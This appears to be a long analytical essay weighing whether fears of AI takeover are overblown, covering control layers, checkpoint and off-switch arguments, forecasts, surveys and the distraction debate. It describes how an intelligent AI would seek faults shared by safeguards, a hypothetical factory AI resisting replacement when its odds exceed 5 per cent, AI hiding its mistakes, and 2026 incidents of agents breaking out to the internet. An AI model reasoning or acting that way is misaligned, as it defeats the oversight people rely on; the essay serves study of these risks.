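Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's abilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they deny that its power must grow too. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them change the climate. On this view, AI is one more tool, and it will not be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI themselves.

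Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the feared loss of control into two steps. AI first gains power by becoming more capable, then uses that power against people. Those who fear superintelligence mostly expect AI to gain power, so they try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from gaining power, however capable it becomes. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, calls this difference the heart of the disagreement.

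Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take their methods for controlling AI largely from ordinary engineering. Suppose a company lets an AI make its payments. The company can give the AI access to one account and nothing else. A simpler program can check each payment, and an automatic limit can stop all payments if the hourly total is unusually high. Staff can keep the power to reverse a payment for a day, and auditors can review the records every month. Nobody has to approve every payment in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring such approval would either lead staff to approve payments without checking them or slow the company so much that it lost business to a less careful rival.

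If four safeguards each stop 90 per cent of dangerous actions and fail independently, only 1 in 10,000 gets past them all. If one fault disables three of them, 1 in 10 gets through. Accidents seldom hit a fault that several safeguards share, but an intelligent opponent would look for one. The good safety record of aircraft is therefore better evidence that layers of control prevent accidents than that they would stop an AI trying to get past them. Computer security is a closer comparison because the attackers are intelligent, and there the defenders win often but not always.

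Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the market to favour control, because AI that makes costly mistakes is bad for business. They cite self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse results and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They add that competition has often made industries less safe, from mining to meatpacking, until regulators made companies pay for the harm they caused.

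The example of self-driving cars has limits, some of which they acknowledge. A very large company might destroy civilisation before it suffered commercially, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. Very large companies and the military are two of the settings in which a takeover is easiest to imagine. Car crashes are also obvious to everyone, while an AI that hid its mistakes might keep its customers.

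oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that effects which arrive gradually at first do not show that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. dkalish expects profit and the rivalry between the United States and China to push aside the obstacles that slow its spread. If they are right, companies will hand important jobs to AI before anyone has built good safeguards around it.

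The claim that people with AI will always match AI alone is more doubtful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concede that people add almost nothing to a computer in chess, but they think few important tasks reward fast calculation the way chess does. If they are wrong, people may keep the formal power to decide but approve choices they cannot assess.

### How many chances people would get

Some sceptics accept that a superintelligence could be hostile but argue that people would have many opportunities to prevent a disaster. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. Pinker wrote in 2018 that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamper-proof computer was "don't build one". The neuroscientist Blake Richards and three colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, so it would want to keep people alive until the whole economy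 could run without human labour. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from people who misuse AI.

Swoboda and colleagues list five checkpoints. People decide whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the entire economy, and whether to give the superintelligence access to weapons of mass destruction. If it threatens them anyway, they can shut it down. According to this argument, people can therefore prevent the disaster.

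Every checkpoint except the decision to build comes after the superintelligence exists, and Swoboda and colleagues expect little from the later ones. They argue that a superintelligence might earn money, win people over or break into systems instead of waiting for permission, and that it would prepare for a shutdown. This reply depends heavily on how they define superintelligence. A system that thinks much better than people in nearly every field doesn't automatically have the means to act on its thoughts, especially at first. If abilities grow gradually, people would also reach these checkpoints with systems only slightly better than themselves, and could practise on those.

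Swoboda and colleagues give another reason to doubt that an off switch would be enough, and it doesn't require AI to have superhuman cunning. Power grids and financial networks might come to rely so much on AI that turning it off would cause widespread disruption. A bank that had run on AI for ten years might have no staff left who could do the work. People could still turn the AI off, but they would hesitate more the longer they had relied on it.

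They put more hope in people deciding not to build AGI. That would require people to recognise that they are about to create something dangerous, and everyone able to build it to refrain. Models have gained abilities that their developers did not predict, and tools for examining a model's inner workings can give plausible but wrong explanations. Competition gives companies a reason to play down the danger. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

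The people most worried also believe in this checkpoint. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper in *Science*, warned that people could irreversibly lose control of AI, but also held that there was a responsible path if they had the wisdom to take it. Like Pinker, Yudkowsky and Soares advise that nobody build a superintelligence. Pinker called this straightforward, but they think it would take an international effort to stop companies that are already trying. The checkpoints argument shows that people could choose not to build one, but it offers no evidence about whether companies and governments will make that choice.

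### Whether people are the real danger

Another argument is that the danger comes from people, and AI is only a tool they use. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty, where "frailty" covers ignorance, carelessness, selfishness and malice. AI does harm today when someone believes the hype, gives a careless instruction or wants to hurt others. If AI can threaten humanity only through such failings, reducing them will reduce the threat. People have good reasons to do that anyway, so there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeovers.

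Swoboda and colleagues test the claim that human failings are always necessary. Several research groups might each behave sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender of the claim can call this a failure of coordination, and so a human failing, but by that standard every harm from any technology is due to human failings, and the argument amounts to advice to make fewer mistakes. For the argument to be useful, its defenders have to say which mistakes matter. For example, to judge whether it is careless to let an AI check the training of its successor, they have to ask what a misaligned AI would do with the opportunity. That means studying the takeover scenarios they propose to neglect.

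They also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough. Engineers learn from accidents with most technologies, but they may get only one attempt with a superintelligence. Experts as eminent as Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one camp must be badly wrong.

The argument is right that people can cause the disaster. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people might lose control because somebody deliberately releases a highly independent AI system. Human malice or recklessness would then start the disaster, but the AI's abilities would determine how severe it became.

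Some of the danger from people misusing AI may already exist. In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the assumption that making biological weapons takes hands-on skill a chatbot can't teach. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry for a bomb. One successful bomber doesn't show how many others would fail, and making explosives is different from making viruses. Still, a sceptic who fears people more than machines has at least as much reason as anyone else to want safeguards on AI.

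### Whether early failures would give warning

The bullseye argument concerns which of two targets developers will hit first, giving AI harmless aims or giving it the ability to defeat humanity. Defeating all of humanity is extremely hard, and every complex program so far has had bugs, so the first AI systems with hostile aims would probably be unable to win. Some would try anyway and fail. Governments would then tighten the rules, companies would spend more on safety, and the next hostile system would face better defences.

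The usual objection is that a clever system would wait, as the AI in the paper-clip factory does when its chance of success is below 10 per cent. Defenders of the bullseye argument answer that waiting is risky for the AI, because someone may build a more capable AI with different aims. Suppose the factory's owners plan to replace its AI after six months instead of a year. If the AI accepts this, it makes half a million clips, compared with 10 million if it resists successfully. So it will resist if its chance of success is above 5 per cent. Competition makes the AI rebel when its odds are worse, so more rebellions fail where people can see them.

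Failed rebellions are reassuring only if people learn from them. Suppose five such systems rebel in turn, each with a 7 per cent chance of success. If nothing changes between attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 30 per cent. If people respond to each failure with precautions that halve the next system's chance, the overall chance falls to about 13 per cent. These numbers are invented, and 13 per cent would still be a terrible risk, but the example shows how much the danger depends on the response to each failure.

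People may also fail to recognise a warning. A failed attempt at takeover might look like an ordinary bug, and the system's developer might fix the symptom but not the cause. Several systems that shared the same aims might also cooperate instead of competing, which would remove the pressure on each of them to act early. On the other hand, if many capable systems had good aims, people could use them to find and stop the bad ones. The argument that people could stop a takeover is most convincing if abilities improve slowly and many developers have systems of similar strength. It is much weaker if one system moves far ahead of the rest in a few months, because the first serious attempt might then succeed.

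### Whether the warnings of 2026 led to correction

People did respond to the warnings of 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of its own test results. No leading laboratory had been willing to pause in 2023, so this is evidence that a company will sometimes stop when it sees a problem.

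Other events from the same months suggest the opposite. OpenAI learned of the July break-in from the victim, so its own monitoring had missed it. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, another of its agents reached the internet during training, so the company's August corrections had not closed every gap.

The pauses were also easier than the one the checkpoints argument may require. One company stopped briefly after an embarrassing incident and decided for itself when to start again. Preventing a dangerous superintelligence might require every leading company to stop for much longer, perhaps before anything had gone visibly wrong, while each suspected the others of carrying on. No company has yet been in that situation. A company would provide better evidence of control if it discovered a breach itself, before outsiders were harmed, and kept the system off until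 independent investigators had found the cause.

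## How probable experts and forecasters think it is

Some people have estimated the probability of the whole argument by estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the results. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first made public in 2021). He estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. His argument has six steps, and the probability he gives each one assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

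1. Companies will be able to build, at a bearable cost, AI that makes plans, understands its own situation and outdoes the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy: 65 per cent.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use it: 80 per cent.
3. It will be much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build AI that does, but looks attractive enough to use anyway: 40 per cent.
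4. Some of the AI in use will seek power in ways that do great damage: 65 per cent.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 per cent.
6. That loss will amount to an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

The first two steps have a combined probability of 52 per cent. Including the third lowers it to 21 per cent, the fourth to 14 per cent, and the last two to about 5 per cent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

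Carlsmith's 40 per cent at step five is the probability that people would permanently lose power if AI were already seeking it and doing great damage, a situation he gave only about a one-in-seven chance of arising. People can easily mistake this for the overall chance that AI takes over the world. Anyone who answers step five that way will give a low number, partly because AI may never become capable enough, and will count that doubt twice, since step one already covers it.

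If both of Carlsmith's 40 per cent figures were 80 per cent, his estimate of the risk would be about 21 per cent instead of 5 per cent. When he tried low and high values for his premises, the result ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. His calculation is therefore more useful for finding where two people disagree than for measuring the risk.

### Long chains and vivid stories

Splitting an argument into many steps can make the final probability too low, because most people hesitate to give any one step more than 80 or 90 per cent, even when they should. Giving 80 per cent to each of three steps produces 51 per cent, but dividing the same argument into ten steps and giving 80 per cent to each produces 11 per cent. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by restating his argument with three premises, and again got about 5 per cent. He doubted that this removed much bias, because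 he was already used to thinking in six steps.

A chain also describes only one route to disaster. Carlsmith left out cases in which AI gives the wrong people too much power, so his 5 per cent does not cover every existential risk from AI. If there were four independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one did would be about 19 per cent.

The result also depends on which outcome a person breaks into steps, because a long list of conditions tends to make any outcome look unlikely, including survival. Someone might argue that for humanity to survive, developers must notice that an AI has bad aims, find a remedy, persuade their competitors to use it, and keep it working as AI improves. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance that all four succeed is about 41 per cent. A sceptic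 can answer that people might survive without all four, just as Carlsmith's critics answer that disaster might not need all six of his steps.

Vivid stories cause the opposite error. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people rated it more likely that a California earthquake would cause a flood that drowned over 1,000 people than that a flood anywhere in North America would drown as many. The first can't be more likely, because any such flood in California is also a flood in North America. The earthquake made the flood easier to picture, so people judged it more probable.

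Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he finds it very easy to imagine an AI tricking someone into building and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, replied that the temperature, the sequence and the surroundings all have to be right, and that one mistake ruins the attempt. His objection is a good reason to lower the probability of that scenario. The total risk falls by less because it also includes every other scenario, including those nobody has described, but someone who has only thought about the virus has probably overestimated its likelihood.

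### What AI researchers answered

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Katja Grace, who has also looked for gaps in the standard case for risk, leads the work. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest survey, which researchers answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people invited by mistake.

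In answer to one question, researchers estimated how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the most optimistic quarter gave 1 per cent or less and the highest answers reached 100. About three-quarters of those who answered put the probability at 1 per cent or more, so his conclusion that the field can't agree on anything goes a little too far.

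The median doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent just over a year later, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. The mean is probably the better guide to how much opinion changed, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and a modest change of opinion can therefore move the median straight from 5 to 10.

Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to an earlier round. She told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that she rarely answers requests for extra work from strangers, and suspected that junior people and those keen to be heard reply more often. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked the 2023 round for this kind of bias in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This makes a large distortion by seniority or region less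 likely, but it can't show whether worried people within each group were more likely to reply. The organisers of the latest round also think it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

Newer polls cover different events, so they can't be used to update these figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts judged that, if people carried on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But the examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and $100 billion is only about a thousandth of annual world output. Even with practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10 per cent, including weapons and cyberattacks, but also unemployment and inequality.

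In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether an AI that could improve itself might be a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30 per cent called this very plausible, and another 33 per cent somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The poll is small, and "plausible" could mean 5 per cent to one person and 50 per cent to another.

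### Why so few name extinction as their chief worry

In April 2026 *Nature* reported a result that seems to contradict all this. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) records what AI researchers wrote in the summer of 2024 when asked for the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Intelligibberish's headline, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), misstates the finding, because a person can worry about something without worrying about it most.

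Researchers may mention fake videos before extinction, even if they think extinction is possible, because they see AI producing fake videos today. Similarly, a man who thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of dying of a heart attack in the next twenty years may still say he worries most about his rent, because it is due on Friday and he can do something about it.

The AI Impacts survey found the same pattern within a single group of people. Asked about the next thirty years, 83 per cent of researchers had substantial or extreme concern about AI helping to spread false information, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The same researchers gave a median probability of 10 per cent to extinction or permanent loss of power, so a group can consider an outcome fairly probable and still rank it low among its worries.

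These results are still hard to reconcile. A 10 per cent chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, which should put it above almost anything else on the list. Some researchers may have been thinking of humanity losing power without anyone dying, or of a disaster centuries away. Others may not take their number as seriously as they would a 10 per cent chance that their next flight will crash. The 3 per cent figure is some evidence for this, but it is weak because the two surveys reached different people.

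A question about one worry is too narrow to support the conclusion O'Donovan and colleagues draw from it, that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. They also counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4 per cent, and some of those answers may concern the same danger. About 5 per cent of the 99,516 people they invited finished the survey, a response rate no better than that of AI Impacts.

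They also object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because they think this treats researchers as having special access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker when the organisers publish the spread of answers, since a range of 1 to 25 per cent across the middle half of answers makes the disagreement clear.

### Forecasters against experts

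If AI researchers have no special skill at prediction, people who do might be a better guide. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about the near future. The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the two groups were meant to move closer to agreement by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill.

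After months of argument, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. The experts' figure is well below the 10 per cent in the latest AI Impacts survey, but the AI Impacts question has no deadline and also covers outcomes where people survive but permanently lose power.

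In 2024 the Institute published a second attempt, with 22 people it had chosen because they disagreed. The worried participants, all experts, gave a median probability of 20 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12 per cent. Neither side moved much towards the other.

The organisers also asked the participants to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether independent testers would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the participants expected even their best questions to narrow the disagreement very little. Learning the answer to one of the strongest would, on average, close their gap of 20 percentage points by about 1 point.

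The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. This suggests that many of the sceptics think AI could go very badly, but expect it to take far longer. The figures don't show that the sceptics share the fear of extinction, because these outcomes are broader than an existential catastrophe.

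Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as evidence. A forecaster may start from how often something has happened before. No technology has wiped out our species in its roughly 300,000 years, so he starts with a very low probability and needs a lot of evidence to raise it. An AI researcher may start from how the systems work. If he sees a way for training to produce unwanted aims and no reliable way to prevent it, the long history of human survival doesn't reassure him, because no superintelligence existed during that time. Both can reason carefully, read the same test results and reach probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred.

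How worried experts are may also depend on how well they know the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that people might not be able to control. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts knew least about such ideas. Reading more about AI safety might make them worry more, but it is just as possible that people read about it because they are already worried.

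### How good the numbers are as evidence

We can't test an estimate of extinction risk the way we can test a weather forecaster's 10 per cent chances of rain, by counting how often it rains on those days. Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecast. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years, and skill at those may not carry over to questions about the year 2100.

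The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions, which had resolved by mid-2025. Their overall accuracy on these questions therefore gives no reason to prefer the lower estimate of extinction risk to the higher one.

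Both groups predicted AI progress badly, and the superforecasters did worse. The experts had given a 21 per cent chance to the score AI reached on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, and the superforecasters had given it 9 per cent. On MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, the figures were 25 and 7 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. A superforecaster whose low estimate of extinction depended on slow progress now has good reason to raise it. But a high test score is evidence only of how capable AI will become, and he may have had other reasons to expect people to survive.

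Experts also disagree about events that people can check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less. If the AI proof for the Navier–Stokes problem holds up, AI solved one of these problems within about a year of the survey, and the more doubtful quarter was too cautious.

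Selection also affects the numbers in two opposing ways, and nobody knows which effect is larger. People often go into AI research because they think AI will be powerful, which raises their estimate of Carlsmith's first step. But people who think the work will probably kill everyone have a strong reason to do something else, so those who stay may be unusually hopeful about the later steps.

Some samples are much more selective than the surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before the speakers began, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and time had passed, but the estimate was probably higher mainly because of who chose to come. The campaign group Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former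 employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one in two, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at one in ten or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are overrepresented. The interviews show that some well-informed people are very worried, but they can't show how common that is.

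### Whether markets expect a catastrophe

Some economists prefer market prices to surveys, because investors lose money when they are wrong. If investors thought everyone might soon be dead, they would have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which would raise interest rates. Expecting a huge AI boom would also raise rates, since people who expect to be much richer later see little point in saving now. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that inflation-adjusted interest rates were too low for markets to be expecting either disaster or a boom within 30 years.

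The test works only for large, early risks. If lenders believe there is a 20 per cent chance that nobody will be alive in ten years to repay them or spend the money, they need about 2.3 percentage points more interest each year to make up for it. For the 10 per cent chance within a decade that Hubinger gave, they need about 1 point more. For a 3 per cent chance by 2100, they need about 0.04 of a point more, which nobody could distinguish from the ordinary effects of inflation and government borrowing. Share prices are no better as a test, because a 10 per cent chance of extinction should take about a tenth off the value of a company's distant profits, and good financial results can hide that.

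Also, nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. An investor who is sure that others have overlooked the danger can bet on rising interest rates, but he makes money only if other investors become alarmed before the catastrophe. Otherwise he keeps losing money until it happens. He therefore has little reason to correct the market's mistake, which weakens the usual argument that prices reflect what the best-informed people know.

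Someone who expects AI to end the world soon can still profit from that belief by taking the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Others who expect an early catastrophe could do the same on a larger scale by borrowing heavily and spending the money. But banks limit what they lend, and most people who give extinction a 10 per cent chance don't want to be ruined if it doesn't happen. Calm markets are some evidence that most investors don't expect a catastrophe within a few years, but very weak evidence that investors have thought about the risk and found it small.

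### Whether the spread shows exaggeration

Expert estimates match neither extreme of the debate. Most surveyed researchers put the risk far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster, and their answers don't support the claim that the field as a whole expects extinction. The estimates also conflict with Prakash Narayanan's "literally zero". Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent comes to about 30 million expected deaths.

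Estimates between those ends differ enough to change what people should do. The imaginary treaty that halves the risk but causes 50 million deaths is worth having only if the chance of extinction is above 1.25 per cent. At the experts' 3 per cent, it would save an expected 120 million lives. At the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, it would save an expected 15 million, fewer than the 50 million lost.

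Averaging the two figures doesn't settle the question, because the answer depends on which average is used. The ordinary average of 3 and 0.38 per cent is 1.7 per cent, which favours the treaty. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for small probabilities because it averages their ratios, is 1.1 per cent, which goes against it. Choosing between the figures requires examining the reasons behind them, which are the disputes about capability, aims and control.

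A low forecast may also assume that people will act to reduce the risk. One reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists probably expect governments to ban or restrict the most dangerous AI. If a forecaster thinks the risk would be 5 per cent without new rules and 0.5 per cent with them, and is almost sure they will be adopted, he will report a figure close to 0.5 per cent. If legislators then take his forecast as proof that the fear is overblown and don't adopt the rules, the risk is 5 per cent by his own estimate.

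## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Many critics object that the extinction warnings leave too little attention for the harm AI is already doing. They don't argue about how likely extinction is. Their argument has four steps.

1. The public, journalists and legislators can attend to only a few problems at a time.
2. Talk of extinction uses up much of the attention they give to AI.
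3. They therefore neglect present harms, such as biased decisions, fraud, surveillance and lost work.
4. So talk of extinction does more harm than good.

If all four steps are right, extinction gets too much attention, which is one meaning of "overblown". But that wouldn't make extinction any less likely. A town council may spend so many meetings on flood defences that it neglects the roads, but the state of the roads doesn't show how likely a flood is.

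### Who makes the argument

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made this argument in 2023 in Scientific American (*AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*). Their examples of harm included wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. In November 2026 Bender told El Español (*Emily Bender, experta en IA*) that people who predict doom and people who promise utopia tell the same story, since both treat all-powerful AI as inevitable and close. She thinks such machines are fiction, and complained that the media ask only whether they will be good or bad.

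Timnit Gebru studied bias in AI at Google, which she left in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. She told CNN that the conversation about AI keeps moving to hypothetical autonomous machines and rivalry between countries. According to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she thinks this draws attention from algorithmic discrimination, unexplained decisions and the power of a few companies. She also objects to the laws that alarm produces. MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA* reports her view that politicians draft bad bills in a hurry, relying on companies' press releases instead of asking expert mathematicians.

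In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) calls for urgent laws on dangers such as fraud, AI-generated child abuse images and deepfakes in elections. He believes Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but he cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert, who says claims like theirs can create a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it. Ball adds that alarm can shift blame. Journalists widely reported that the AI behind the Hugging Face break-in had "gone rogue", which drew attention away from the engineers who had turned off its safeguards and left it a route to the internet.

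Marcus takes many of the risks seriously. He expects machines to become superintelligent eventually, and he wrote in March 2026 that society should work much harder on AI safety even if it has 10 or 20 years. But he rejects the idea of extinction by 2030, and he complained in the same essay that "unrealistic melodrama sucks away attention" from cybercrime, misinformation and deepfake pornography. In September he claimed that a decade of doom talk had mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He also worries that people who have heard too many false alarms will ignore a true one.

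Present harms can be very large. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* cites Yuval Abraham's reporting that the Israeli army used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. The article argues that speculation about AI escaping control helps people avoid thinking about AI that does exactly what it is told.

### What headlines do to people's worries

The best direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments from the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

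Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

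The table gives the average change among people who read the extinction headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, some will seem confirmed by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Experiment | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 | Yes |
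| | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | Just missed |
| | Third | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, though this effect was not significant when the third experiment repeated the question on a ten-point scale. If extinction talk distracted people, their ratings of present harms should have fallen. The only rating that fell was in the second experiment, where people thought present harms would matter slightly less, by under half a point out of ten, and this result narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. The larger third experiment found no such fall. Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing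 present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whatever they had read.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about attention, because someone can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a newspaper has only one front page and a legislature has a limited number of days. Critics also worry about years of coverage, and by 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of news about extinction. Opinion may have changed since then. The Nation quotes the data scientist David Shor's finding that 64 per cent of American voters now think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

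*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, reaches a similar judgement. It treats the experiments as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individuals from present harms, but considers its effect on funding, regulators and political agendas an open question.

### Newspapers, budgets and laws

The evidence about institutions is patchier. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins as evidence that alarming coverage of AI often has existential themes. That shows that newspapers cover extinction, but not that they would otherwise have given the space to stories about bias.

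Disconnect's *Generative AI is a societal disaster* makes the more specific complaint that a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence got a great deal of press attention in October 2025, just as a deepfake video was disrupting the Irish presidential election. But the statement drew attention from the deepfake only if editors would otherwise have given the deepfake more space, and they might have run an unrelated story instead.

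Talk of extinction also faded for a while, which allows a rough test of the argument. If it had been crowding out concern about present harms, that concern should then have grown. Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how, after the alarm of 2023, people moved on to using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties. This is an impression, not a measurement, but it suggests that convenience may reduce both kinds of worry more than either reduces the other.

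Funding is easier to measure than attention. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the public statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. One grant is weak evidence, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch complains that people focused on long-term AI risk receive "outsized resources". The larger grant doesn't contradict that complaint, because a cause can receive more money while its share of the total shrinks. Some donors who fund work on extinction risk might otherwise have given to work on malaria or pandemics rather than AI ethics.

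In the fullest philosophical assessment of the argument, Swoboda and colleagues looked at laws. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Neither case fits the idea that politicians were too preoccupied with extinction to notice other harms.

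The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 fits the distraction argument better, because three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction. Swoboda and colleagues answer that an international summit naturally deals with global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. This is a reasonable defence of one meeting, provided national governments then deal with the other harms. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned policymakers not to be distracted by them, but said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

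All these cases predate the alarm of autumn 2026, which was much louder. The federal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic is one sign that regulators can still pursue risks to consumers during such a period, but it is too early to know which laws the alarm will produce or delay.

### Whether extinction talk is the cause

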